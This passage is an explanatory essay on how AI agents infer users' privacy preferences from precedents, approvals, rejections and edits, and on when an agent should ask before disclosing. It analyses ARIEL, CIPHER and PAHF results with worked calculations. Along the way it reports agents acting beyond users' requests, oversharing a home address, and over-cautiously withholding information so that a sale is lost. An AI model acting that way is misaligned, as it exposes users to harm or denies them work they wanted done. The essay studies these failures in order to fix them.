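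But people may not want to settle much in advance, however good the tools are. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background. Some approved each of an agent's actions individually, some had a model review them, and some wrote rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for different kinds of consequence. The people who wrote rules chose "ask" in 114 of their 140 rules. In that group, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond the user's original request, 133 of them after the user had approved them on the spot. The group also had the highest approval rate for all seven such actions in the study. Some of those approvals may have been sincere, since a person can welcome something they didn't request. Even so, an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and it protects the person only if they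 answer carefully when asked.

### How one decision can settle the next

People who can't or won't write rules still leave decisions behind, and some decisions clearly imply others. If someone has given a bank their full Social Security number to open an account, they would presumably give the same bank part of the number for the same purpose. Flemings and colleagues built ARIEL to draw inferences of this kind. It works as follows:

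1. A language model reads the person's past decisions and writes four ranked lists. They rank types of data by sensitivity, senders by their authority to pass the data on, recipients by how far the person trusts them, and purposes or conditions by how relevant and protective they are. Level 1 is always the safest. If the person has let parents see something and refused to let friends see it, parents go on a safer level than friends. Where the decisions give no guidance, the model relies on general norms.
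2. When a request arrives, ARIEL retrieves past requests that are identical or differ in just one of the five parts.
3. The model finds the level of the part that differs, in both the old request and the new one.
4. ARIEL applies two rules. An old approval carries over if the new request is on the same level or a safer one. An old refusal carries over if the new request is on the same level or a riskier one.
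5. Every decision that carries over counts as one vote, and the majority decides. If there are no votes or the votes are tied, the agent asks the person.

For the bank, the two rules give these results:

| Earlier decision | New request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the full number | Part of the number | Share |
| Refused part of the number | The full number | Withhold |
| Approved part of the number | The full number | Ask |
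| Refused the full number | Part of the number | Ask |

The last two rows show the largest difference between ARIEL and a model that simply reads the person's history. Such a model might predict that someone who gave part of the number would give the rest. ARIEL doesn't, because agreeing to a smaller disclosure doesn't imply agreeing to a larger one.

The method could have helped in Toronto. Suppose Robb had once approved sending his address to a buyer after he accepted an offer, and a new buyer wants the address before he has accepted one. Only the condition differs, but the new one protects him less, so the old approval doesn't cover this request and the agent asks him.

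This works only if the records have the right level of detail. If they name each buyer, the new request differs from the earlier one in both recipient and condition, so ARIEL won't compare the two. If they contain only "for a sale", the requests look identical and the address is shared.

### When the ranking is wrong

The two rules are strict, but the lists they rely on are a language model's guesses. A single list may also be unable to represent one person's preferences. Flemings and colleagues give the example of someone who considers their income more sensitive than their Social Security number when dealing with a parent, but less sensitive when dealing with a friend. Suppose the model has seen mostly decisions about sharing with parents, so it puts income on the riskier level. The person then tells a friend their income, and the friend asks for their Social Security number for the same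 purpose. Because the list ranks the number as safer, the agent treats the earlier approval as covering it and sends it. The agent has applied the rules correctly but over-shared one of the most damaging facts it holds. Separate lists for each kind of recipient would fix this case, but the agent would have fewer decisions to build each list from.

Another weakness is that decisions carry over between items on the same level. Flemings and colleagues show a list of six sensitivity levels that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for one participant. The fourth is "Contact information and social connections". If the model places both a phone number and a list of friends there, approval to share the number also implies approval to share the list. Unlike inferring that part of a number can be shared because the whole number can, this requires guessing that two different things are alike, which this view was supposed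 to rule out.

Flemings and colleagues examined 20 of ARIEL's mistakes with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ten came from badly ranked lists, often because an item appeared only once or twice in the person's history. One past decision about a housemate, for example, is weak evidence of how far the person trusts housemates in general. In five more, the model put an item on the wrong level, and the last five involved past decisions that seemed to contradict the person's answer.

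They also examined 20 mistakes by the same model when it read the history directly and explained its reasoning. In 14, it treated different things as equivalent, for example by assuming that a person who shared contacts with parents and close friends would share them with housemates. In five, it refused because no precedent fitted, even though it had the option of giving no answer. The model was less accurate overall when asked for explanations, because it made false statements about the person's preferences and then relied on them. An explanation from ARIEL is easier to check, since it consists of a past decision and two positions on a list. But no study has tested whether users would notice that a list is wrong.

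### What the 40.6% measures

Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on answers from two older surveys, using 500 people from the first and 302 from the second. In the first, people judged what the provider of a voice assistant could pass on, such as the content of their emails to a partner. In the second, they judged flows of students' data, such as a professor telling parents about poor grades. The researchers treated 60 of each person's answers as past decisions and ten more as new requests, for 5,000 and 3,020 test requests. Neither survey was about AI agents, and both asked what was acceptable, which may differ from what people would do. The researchers also removed neutral answers from the voice assistant survey, though an agent should probably ask the user about many of those cases.

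The table shows GPT-5's results, with separate F1 scores for correctly sharing and correctly withholding. Coverage is 100% where the table doesn't give it.

| | Smart home: sharing | Withholding | Education: sharing | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms the model already knows | 27.1% | 78.3% | 62.9% | 55.6% |
| Norms taken from the survey | 58.4% | 71.1% | 51.2% | 69.2% |
| The person's history | 79.0% | 90.6% | 74.0% | 82.9% |
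| History, with the option to abstain | 80.0% (coverage 98%) | 91.1% | 74.4% (coverage 98%) | 83.2% |
| ARIEL | 87.4% (coverage 76%) | 94.2% | 84.8% (coverage 53%) | 89.2% |

Norms alone worked poorly. An agent that shared everything would score 52% for sharing in the smart-home data and 63% in the education data, while one that withheld everything would score 79% and 70% for withholding. GPT-5 with only norms hardly beats the first agent on sharing or the second on withholding, though unlike them it gets some of both kinds of decision right. But the norms were crude, and those for the smart-home data included blanket rules such as never giving anything to neighbors. A better test of shared norms would use the majority's answer to each request.

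Flemings and colleagues' headline result is that ARIEL reduces the F1 error for sharing by 40.6%, which they describe as a comparison with standard reasoning from a person's history. This figure comes from GPT-5 on the education data. With history and the option to abstain, GPT-5 scored 74.4%, an error of 25.6 points. ARIEL scored 84.8%, an error of 15.2 points, which is 40.6% lower.

But the two scores cover different requests, because GPT-5 abstained on only 59 of the 3,020, while ARIEL referred 1,417 to the user. The requests ARIEL referred were harder than average.

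Flemings and colleagues also report how well the models did with plain history, and no option to abstain, on just the requests that ARIEL decided. That allows a fair comparison:

| F1 for sharing | History, all requests | History, requests ARIEL decided | ARIEL, same requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Education** | | | |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 82.0% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.9% | 78.7% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 81.8% | 84.0% |
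| **Smart home** | | | |
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 85.7% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.8% | 87.0% | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.4% | 86.5% | 86.6% |

On the same requests, ARIEL reduces GPT-5's error in the education data from 18.0 points to 15.2, about 16%. It makes almost no difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the smart-home data. Between 62% and 98% of ARIEL's advantage over plain history, depending on the model and the survey, comes from leaving out the harder requests. Flemings and colleagues acknowledge that identifying these requests drives the improvement.

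That is still a useful result, because the models were bad at recognizing when they didn't know enough. GPT-5 abstained on about 2% of requests when it had the option, and the small model Gemma 3 4B abstained on one of 8,020 requests. Checking for a precedent gives an agent a reason to stop that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The result also suggests a simpler design, in which the agent uses precedents only to decide whether to ask, and uses the person's whole history to decide the answer. In the smart-home data, such an agent would do about as well as ARIEL.

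Other signals might identify the hard requests equally well. For example, EgoVeil's score gap also identified likely errors. The methods have not been compared with each referring the same number of requests to the user, so the results show that looking for precedents is a good way to decide when to ask, but not that it is the best way.

The case for ARIEL's rules may be stronger for small models, which would matter for an agent that runs on a phone. ARIEL raised Gemma 3 4B's F1 for sharing from 62.5% to 75.5% in the smart-home data and from 63.4% to 80.4% in the education data, compared with giving the model history and the option to abstain. But Flemings and colleagues don't report Gemma's results with plain history on the requests that ARIEL decided, so some of this gain must also come from asking more often.

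### What a handful of precedents can settle

Sixty decisions are far more than a few corrections. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smart-home data, Flemings and colleagues cut the history from 60 decisions to 20. ARIEL's F1 for sharing fell by only 3.4%, compared with 8.8% for history with the option to abstain. The researchers describe ARIEL as the more robust method, but its coverage also dropped substantially, so it stayed accurate partly by deciding fewer cases.

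The drop follows from the requirement that requests differ in no more than one part. In an invented example, an agent handles ten types of data, ten recipients and ten purposes, which makes 1,000 possible requests. Any one of them has 27 neighbors that differ in a single part. If past decisions are spread at random, the chance that at least one of them is identical to the new request or a neighbor of it is:

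| Past decisions | Chance of a usable comparison |
|---|---|
| 60 | 82% |
| 20 | 43% |
| 5 | 13% |

Comparing a new request with a precedent may not settle whether to share the information, as when the person has approved sharing part of a Social Security number. An agent with five corrections that acted only on stated rules and clear precedents would have to ask about nearly everything.

Real errands repeat, so someone who books a restaurant every week soon has a precedent for giving restaurants a phone number. But the surveys made ARIEL's task easier in another way, because every request used the same fixed vocabulary. A working agent would have to decide whether "my cell" and "phone number" are the same type of data, or whether collecting a keyboard and collecting a lamp are the same purpose.

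The stricter an agent is about what counts as the same request, the less it can learn from each correction. Tonni ran into this problem with memory rules. The prototype required the user to confirm which task a request belonged to, and it blocked all 12 test requests in which the same task had a new name. A language model correctly matched 11 of 12 other same-task pairs and did not match any different tasks, but letting it decide brings back some of the guesswork.

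### When precedents conflict

In one of ARIEL's mistakes, a participant had refused to let a voice assistant pass their bank details to business and finance add-ons for making transactions. The new request was identical except that it had no purpose. ARIEL ranked a request without a purpose as riskier, so it applied the earlier refusal and withheld the details. But the participant had called the new request appropriate.

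Flemings and colleagues treat this as a contradiction in the person's answers. It may well be one, since participants in the smart-home survey judged about 180 scenarios each, and few people would stay attentive throughout. But the participant may have had a reason. "Making transactions" implies that money could leave the account, whereas a request with no stated purpose may have seemed harmless. In that case, the answers were consistent and the ranking was wrong. An agent that has only the two answers can't tell which explanation is right. If the person was careless, it should disregard an answer, but if the person had a reason, it should change the ranking.

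ARIEL resolves such conflicts by majority vote, which is a poor way to handle a change of mind. Suppose Robb has approved sending his address to buyers three times. Then he has an unpleasant visitor and refuses the next identical request. The vote is now three to one in favor of sharing, so the agent sends his address to the next buyer. He would have to refuse three times in total before the agent asked him, and four times before it withheld the address without asking. EgoVeil follows the newest decision, so it would withhold his address after the first refusal.

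Flemings and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask the person whenever precedents conflict, and could occasionally check whether old preferences still hold. Asking fits the strict view better than voting does, because if the person has decided both ways, there is no clear precedent, even if one decision is more common. Asking also lets the agent find out what distinguished the two cases, such as whether the purpose mattered in the bank example, instead of collecting one more yes or no.

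## What an approval, a rejection or an edit reveals

If the agent asks Robb, it gets another correction but still has to work out what that correction means. Suppose Muse had shown him this draft: "I'm on my own tonight, so any time after nine is fine. Come to 12 Oak Street." He could approve it, reject it, or change the second sentence to "Meet me at the station."

### Approvals

If Robb approves the draft, the agent can't tell whether he wants the buyer to have his address. He may want that, or he may be cooking dinner and tapping the button to clear his screen, or he may trust the agent because it handled the last five buyers well.

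People who have to approve many requests become more likely to do so without paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue*. Claude Code is a coding agent that used to ask before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the company also arranged a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers each saw one clearly dangerous command partway through a session. Only 13.6% stopped it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

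Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check. People may well be more careful about disclosures, since the testers had none of their own work at stake and one's own address is easier to recognize than a dangerous command. But the figures give a rough idea of how little an approval can mean. If someone approves 97% of the messages they want to send and 86.4% of those they don't, then by Bayes' rule an approval multiplies the odds that they wanted the message by 97/86.4, or about 1.12. An agent that thought the chances were even should now put them at 53%. A rejection multiplies the odds that they didn't want it by 13.6/3, or about 4.5, which moves even chances to 82%.

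Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of single commands. Plans may contain more mistakes, but people may also read a rare, larger question more carefully. An agent might therefore learn more by asking Robb once whether it can give buyers his address before he accepts an offer than by asking him to approve 20 messages that contain it.

Trust also makes approvals harder to interpret. In *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ten people organized a simulated seminar series through an agent over two days. They became more comfortable handing over tasks and relied on the agent more. Their trust may have been justified, but people who rely on an agent more are likely to check it less, so their later approvals may be weaker evidence than their earlier ones. An agent that only counts approvals would give both the same weight.

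### Rejections

A rejection is better evidence that something was wrong, but it doesn't show what. Each of the five parts of a request may or may not have been a problem, which makes 32 combinations. A rejection rules out only the combination in which all five parts were fine. It doesn't rule out even that one if Robb stopped the message because of the price or because he had decided to keep the keyboard.

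The agent's guess about what was wrong determines what it does next. If it thinks the address should never be shared, it will withhold the address from a courier Robb has hired. If it thinks the problem was only this buyer, it will give the address to the next stranger who asks.

Some refusals don't express a lasting preference. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people modified phones for a week. The phones recorded when apps used sensitive data or functions, such as when Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks while the user was playing Solitaire, and took occasional screenshots. Participants later reviewed some of these moments and said they would have blocked about a third of the requests. Their decisions depended on whether the type of data worried them and whether they understood why the app needed it. Someone who refuses because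 they see no reason for a request may agree once they know the reason, but an agent that records only the refusal will keep withholding the data.

A second rejection of a similar message may not make the agent any less uncertain. It learns more when Robb rejects one message and approves another that differs in only one part. If he stops his address from going to a buyer before a deal but lets it go to a similar buyer after one, the deal probably made the difference. The agent can also ask which part was wrong, and Robb can answer with one more tap if it offers him a short list.

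### Edits

When Robb replaces his address with the station, the agent learns which words he wanted to change and one message he will accept, but not why he made the change. He may want to meet strangers in public, or he may happen to be near the station at nine. He also left in "I'm on my own tonight", which many people wouldn't want a stranger to know. Perhaps he doesn't mind, or perhaps he noticed only the address.

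Research on learning from edits has mostly dealt with writing assistants. In 2024, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced a framework called PRELUDE. The agent infers a preference from past edits, states it in words and uses it to write the next text. Their method for doing this, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. When a new task arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar past tasks and the preference it recorded for each. If it retrieves several, a language model merges them into one description.
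2. The agent writes its text with that description in the prompt.
3. The user edits the text. The cost is the edit distance, the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to get from one version to the other.
4. If the cost is within a set tolerance, CIPHER records the description it used as right for this task. Otherwise, a language model proposes a preference that would explain the edit, and CIPHER records that.

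Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 as both the agent and the user. The simulated user's preferences varied with the kind of document (bullet points for Wikipedia pages, for example), but the agent wasn't told which kind it had. Compared with no learning, the best versions of CIPHER cut the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. An agent given the true preferences would have cut it by 86% and 94%. In a small check, three people edited summaries to fit assigned preferences. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those from the agent given the preferences.

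Two simpler methods learned one preference for all documents. Their summaries needed 20% and 35% more editing than those of an agent that learned nothing.

### Training on incomplete edits

CIPHER leaves the model unchanged. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) retrains it, and points out that one edit can serve as three kinds of training signal. The model can learn to copy the edited text, to prefer the edited text to its own, or to reduce the edit distance. The paper analyzes all three mathematically and tests the first two.

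The preference method raises this quantity, averaged over all the edits:

log σ( β · [ log(π(e)/π₀(e)) − log(π(o)/π₀(o)) ] )

Here e is the edited text and o is the original. π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a text, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The quantity rises when training makes the edited text more likely relative to the original. In Robb's case, the model would learn that the station is better than the address, but it would get no direct signal about "I'm on my own tonight", which appears in both versions. If it were instead trained to copy the edited message, it would learn to write that sentence.

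Misra and colleagues simulated two kinds of user to see how much this matters. A *strong user* edits a text to satisfy every preference on a list, while a *weak user* picks only some of them to satisfy each time. They collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user, trained Llama 3.1 8B on them, and tested it on 200 new tasks with a strong user. The table shows the edit distance per word of the model's text, so lower is better.

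| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copy the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited text | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choose among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

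Copying a weak user's summaries was hardly better than no training, and the mathematical analysis explains why. Let γ be the smallest chance that a user's edit turns a text into the best possible one. Under the paper's assumptions, editing is guaranteed to close only a fraction γ of the gap between the agent's texts and the best ones. If γ is 0.2, up to 80% of the gap could remain, and collecting more edits of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

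Learning to prefer the edited text held up better with weak users, but it made summaries worse when the edits came from strong users. No method was best in all four tests, so Misra and colleagues also tried choosing among the trained models while a person used them. For each new task, the system picks the model whose output has needed the least editing so far, with a bonus for models it has rarely tried. This approach had the smallest worst-case shortfall.

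That last method is the most relevant to an agent with few corrections. Nobody will edit 10,000 messages for their agent, but a company could train several models on other people's edits and use each new user's corrections to choose among them. The corrections would serve the same purpose as the few questions used to assign someone a privacy profile.

### From writing style to disclosure

Both groups tested preferences about tone and format, but not about what a text reveals. Disclosure preferences should also depend on context, since a blanket rule such as "Robb hides his address" fails when a courier needs the address, just as one writing style fails for five kinds of document. Incomplete edits are probably an even bigger problem for disclosure. A user who wants bullet points can see at a glance that they are missing, but Robb has to think about who will read "I'm on my own tonight" before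 he can object to it.

Edit distance doesn't measure how much information an edit withholds. Robb withholds his exact address by cutting one word when he shortens "12 Oak Street" to "Oak Street", but he could change eight words without withholding anything by shortening "Hi there, thanks so much for your message" to "Hello". Under CIPHER's rule, the address edit could fall within the tolerance, and the system would then record the preference for giving the full address as correct. An agent that learns about disclosure should instead compare the facts in the two versions and treat the removal of even one as a correction.

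Long and colleagues come closer to this, because their system turns edits and instructions into written rules for dealing with other people. In their example, a professor asks to give a seminar by Zoom. No rule covers this, so the agent asks the organizer, who types "Zoom is allowed." The system saves this as a rule it can apply if another speaker asks. Robb's edit could similarly become "Suggest a public meeting place until Robb has accepted an offer", which he could read and change. But the saved rule may be broader than the organizer's decision. The organizer may have made an exception for one sought-after professor, and someone who relies on the agent may approve the general rule without noticing that it covers every speaker.

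### Mistakes that nobody corrects

An agent gets corrections mainly for things it does or proposes. Suppose Muse reacts to Robb's complaint by withholding his address from everyone, including a buyer whose offer he has accepted. The buyer gives up and buys another keyboard. Robb sees only that his keyboard hasn't sold, so he doesn't know about the refusal and can't correct it. Muse receives no further complaints, and its caution looks like a success. This is *one-sided evidence*, because an agent that withholds something rarely finds out that sharing it would have been fine.

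Evidence about over-sharing is also incomplete, because the harm may come late or go unnoticed. Robb found out because a stranger came to his home. If the buyer had kept the address without using it, Robb might never have known. Silence is therefore weak evidence of consent. Suppose an agent has given out his address ten times, and he would object to each disclosure but has only a one in ten chance of noticing it. The chance that he notices none is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so ten silences should raise the odds that he doesn't object by a factor of only about three. A system that stored each silence as a confirmation would have ten precedents for sharing.

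The usual remedy for one-sided evidence is to occasionally try the less favored option, which the bonus for rarely used models encourages. An agent shouldn't send out an address as an experiment, but it could show Robb a proposed message that it would normally hold back, or give him a weekly list of what it left out. His answers would cover both kinds of mistake, though the list works only if he reads it.

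### Answers that change with the question

People's answers also depend on when and how they are asked. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 article by Alessandro Acquisti, Laura Brandimarte and George Loewenstein for the point that disclosure decisions vary with how the context is framed. Field studies of phones show that this variation can be large.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, followed 131 Android users for an average of 32 days. Just after an app made a request, the phone sometimes prompted the person to say whether they would have allowed it. Participants wanted to block 60% of these requests, compared with about a third in the 2015 study, where people had looked back over their week. The two groups also differed, so the timing of the questions may not explain the higher rate.

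Phones usually ask the first time an app wants a type of data and apply that answer from then on. In the 2017 study, this rule matched 84% of people's answers. Many participants' decisions depended on which app they were using and whether the requesting app was visible. A classifier that used such cues and the person's past decisions was at least 95% accurate while asking less often. The same cues could matter for an agent. Robb may be happy for it to send his address while he is reading the conversation, but not while he is asleep.

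Wijesekera and colleagues criticize earlier researchers for deleting conflicting decisions, in which someone denied an app a permission and later allowed it. They report that these conflicts occur nearly half the time in real use, and argue that the conflicts reflect real preferences rather than experimental mistakes. If they are right, an agent that treats conflicting decisions as noise will discard much of what it could learn about context.

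The 2017 answers were also partly hypothetical. The requests were real, but participants said what they would have done, so a refusal didn't stop an app from working. In the phone study by Liu and colleagues, where people set the permissions on their own phones, only 19% of the settings were refusals. The studies counted different things and recruited different people, but the gap is consistent with people refusing more readily when refusing has no consequences. The tests of CIDER and ARIEL also relied on hypothetical questions. A model that does well on those tests may still be too cautious for real errands, where refusing can mean losing a sale.

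Handing the task to an agent changes people's answers in yet another way. Guo and colleagues compared the CIDER participants who had read that a person was sharing the information with those who had read that the person's AI assistant was doing it. They found no clear difference in overall acceptance. But identifying details mattered more when the AI was sharing:

- **People sharing their own information** accepted brief or moderately detailed messages that fully identified them about 24 percentage points less often if an AI was sending them.
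- **People receiving someone's own information** accepted fully identifying messages 28 to 30 points less often.
- **People receiving information about a third person** accepted fully identifying messages 13 to 15 points less often, but accepted the two more detailed anonymous versions 14 to 16 points more often.

These figures come from an exploratory analysis of different people's reactions to imagined messages, and they might change again after people have used an agent for a month. Still, they are a reason not to treat someone's old messages as approvals. If Robb has sent his address to ten buyers himself, the agent can't tell from that whether he is willing to have it send the address for him.

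### A change of mind or a slip

When Robb's latest answer contradicts his earlier ones, he may have changed his mind or hit the wrong button, or this buyer may have worried him for a reason that isn't in the record. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, designed an agent called PAHF to keep up with changing preferences. For each task, it goes through three steps:

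1. It searches its notes about the person. If the instruction is ambiguous and the notes don't help, it asks one question and saves the answer.
2. It acts.
3. If the person corrects the result, a language model decides whether the correction contains a preference worth keeping. If it does, the agent rewrites the most similar note, or adds a new note if none is similar enough.

In an example from the paper, Kate says that her favorite drink is Coke. When the agent later brings her a Coke while she is sleepy, she explains that she prefers tea at those times. Another day it brings her tea, and she says she now prefers coffee. Her first correction tells the agent when she prefers tea, and her second tells it that her preference has changed. The agent can distinguish the two because she explains them in words, which she wouldn't do by tapping "reject".

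Liang and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, 40 with a household robot and 20 with a shopping agent. In phase 1, the agent started with no notes and learned each person's preferences from feedback. In phase 2, the researchers tested it on new tasks without feedback. In phase 3, they gave each person new preferences and repeated the tasks from phase 1, again with feedback. For example, one person who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink. In phase 4, they tested the agent on the new preferences without feedback. The table shows how often each version of the agent chose correctly in phases 2 and 4.

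| | Robot, original preferences | Robot, new preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, new preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after acting only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

The robot that could only ask questions did worse after the change than one with no memory. Once its notes seemed to cover a task, it stopped asking, so it rarely found out that they were out of date. An agent can therefore end up with one-sided evidence because it is confident as well as because it is cautious. In both tests, most of the improvement came from corrections after the agent acted. Adding questions raised the final score by only 0.5 points for the robot and 3.4 for the shopping agent. The questions helped more at the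 start, when the agent would otherwise have had to guess.

Liang and colleagues also prove that if a person's preferences change K times and the agent updates its notes after the first mistake each time, it makes at most K mistakes on tasks that its notes seem to settle. An agent that never learns from corrections made after it acts can keep making mistakes indefinitely. One mistake per change is a good result when the agent orders the wrong drink, but disclosing a home address even once may be the harm that the person wanted to avoid. The proof also assumes that the person corrects every mistake and that the correction reveals the right action. Both are unlikely when the person never sees the disclosure.

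PAHF can follow a change in preferences, but the tests don't show that it can tell a real change from a mistaken answer. The simulated people were supposed to state their current preferences, so nearly every answer that contradicted the notes reflected a real change. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF doesn't explicitly handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback. A hasty answer can therefore override a considered one, as in EgoVeil.

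To distinguish a change from a slip, an agent needs to know how often each occurs. Suppose that there is a 2% chance that Robb's preference has changed since his last answer. Suppose also that he approves 20% of the messages he doesn't want, because he isn't reading closely, but rejects only 2% of those he does want. If he has always approved and now rejects, the odds that he has changed his mind are

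(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.98 × 0.02) ≈ 0.82, or a 45% chance.

If he has always rejected and now approves, they are

(0.02 × 0.98) / (0.98 × 0.20) = 0.1, or a 9% chance.

A second answer in the same direction raises these chances to 97% and 33%, if Robb's slips are independent. The rates are invented, but approval fatigue makes careless approvals more likely than careless rejections. An agent should therefore take a surprising rejection more seriously than a surprising approval. After one rejection, it has good reason to stop sending the address and ask, whereas after one approval it should send the approved message but keep the old preference.

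An edit is also less likely than a rejection to be an accident. If Robb replaces an address he has approved three times with "Meet me at the station", the agent can be fairly sure that he means it, though he may mean it only for this buyer.

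## Unequal costs of sharing too much and too little, and when to ask

When deciding whether to send Robb's address to the next buyer, the agent has to consider both the 45% chance that he has changed his mind and the harm it would do by guessing wrong. Sending the address against his wishes and withholding it when he wants it sent rarely do the same amount of harm.

### Why the costs differ

If Muse withholds Robb's address when he would have shared it, the buyer can ask again and Robb can send it an hour later, but he can't take the address back if Muse sends it when he would have withheld it. The buyer may pass it on, and the harm may come months later. New risks can appear after a disclosure, which is why *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) defends a right to be forgotten, which lets people revisit what they once shared. That right can make a company delete a record, but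 it helps little once a stranger has read a message.

Sometimes withholding information does more harm than sharing it. Suppose someone who keeps their health private is unconscious, and a paramedic asks their agent about drug allergies. If the agent withholds a penicillin allergy, the person could die before anyone can correct the mistake. Less dramatic refusals also become final once nobody wants the information anymore, as when a deadline passes or the buyer finds another keyboard.

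People seem to consider the cost of withholding. In the phone-permission study by Groschupp and colleagues, participants refused 55% of requests for sensitive data that the task didn't need, but only 8% of requests for data essential to it. The cost of a mistake therefore depends on the whole request, including the recipient and the purpose, so an agent can't assign a fixed cost to each type of data, such as health or address.

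### A threshold for sharing

Let p be the probability that the person would approve of a disclosure. Let c_over be the cost of sharing something they would have withheld, and c_under the cost of withholding something they would have shared. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

- (1 − p) · c_over for sharing
- p · c_under for withholding

Sharing is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which happens when

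p > c_over / (c_over + c_under)

If over-sharing and under-sharing are equally bad, the agent should share whenever approval is more likely than not. If over-sharing is five times as bad, the agent should share only when the chance of approval is above 5/6, or about 83%. In the emergency, wrongly withholding the allergy might be 100 times as bad as wrongly sharing it, which lowers the threshold to 1/101, or about 1%. The agent should then disclose the allergy even if it estimates only a 2% chance that the person would approve.

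To use the rule, the agent needs an estimate of p. One simple approach treats the person as having a fixed approval rate in each context and starts with a *Beta distribution*, which describes how likely each possible rate is before any evidence arrives. Beta(2, 2) is centered on one half, and it works as though the agent had already seen two approvals and two rejections. After a approvals and r rejections, the estimate is

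p = (a + 2) / (a + r + 4)

This is the earlier formula for a shared norm that counts for less as the person makes more decisions, with the norm set to one half and given the weight of four decisions. One half is a reasonable starting point for difficult cases, since participants in Guo and colleagues' study accepted almost exactly half of the disclosures they saw. But those situations all involved breaking a norm, so the starting point for a restaurant booking should probably be higher.

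With a threshold of 5/6, eight approvals and no rejections give 10/12, which equals the threshold but does not exceed it. A ninth approval gives 11/13, or 85%, so the agent can share. If the person has also rejected one request, the agent needs 14 approvals instead of nine, which gives 16/19, or 84%.

### When a question is worth its cost

The agent can also ask. Let p be the probability that the person would want the information shared. Suppose that under-sharing carries a loss of 1, over-sharing a loss of 5 and a question a loss of 0.25, and that the person always answers correctly. Sharing without asking has an expected loss of 5(1 − p), which is below 0.25 only if p is above 0.95. Withholding without asking has an expected loss of p, so it is better than asking only if p is below 0.25. The agent should therefore ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.95.

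Starting from Beta(2, 2), the agent would need 37 approvals in a row before it shared without asking, because its estimate has to exceed 0.95 and 36 approvals would bring it to exactly 38/40, or 0.95. It would need only five rejections in a row before it withheld without asking. If someone sold one item a week and approved every time, the agent would keep asking the same question for more than eight months.

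The next table shows how the number of approvals depends on the cost of over-sharing, with the other two costs unchanged.

| Cost of over-sharing | Approvals needed if the agent can't ask | Agent shares without asking above | Approvals needed if it can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 87.5% | 13 |
| 5 | 9 | 95% | 37 |
| 20 | 39 | 98.75% | 157 |

The option to ask makes the agent slower to share by itself, because it no longer has to choose between two risky guesses.

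Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same principle to agents in general. Their method has a language model list what the user might want, with a probability for each possibility. For each question it might ask, the model estimates how likely each answer is and how its probabilities would change. The value of the question is

(expected value of the best action after the answer) − (value of the best action now)

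and the agent asks only if this exceeds the cost of the question.

Many agents instead ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. Dong and colleagues call such thresholds brittle because someone has to tune them for every task. In the disclosure example, if the agent is 90% sure that Robb would approve, sharing has an expected cost of 0.5, so it should ask. If it is 90% sure that he would refuse, withholding has an expected cost of only 0.1, so it should not ask. The agent is equally confident in both cases, so a fixed threshold would treat them alike. A question is worth most, about 0.83, when p is 5/6, whereas the agent is least confident when p is 50%. Asking about the decisions with the closest scores, as Wang and Zhang do, therefore picks the most valuable questions only if the two errors are equally costly.

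Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so the same uncertainty about a diagnosis justified more questions. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. None of the tasks involved disclosure, but the results suggest a language model can estimate these quantities well enough to be useful.

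A threshold of 95% also requires more accurate probabilities than one of 50%. If a model is right only 85% of the time when its confidence is 97%, each disclosure it makes at that confidence without asking has an expected cost of 0.75, three times the cost of a question.

### When the answers are careless

The calculation so far assumes that the person reads every question and answers it correctly. Suppose instead that Robb approves 20% of the messages he doesn't want and rejects 2% of those he does, as in the example about slips. Asking then costs

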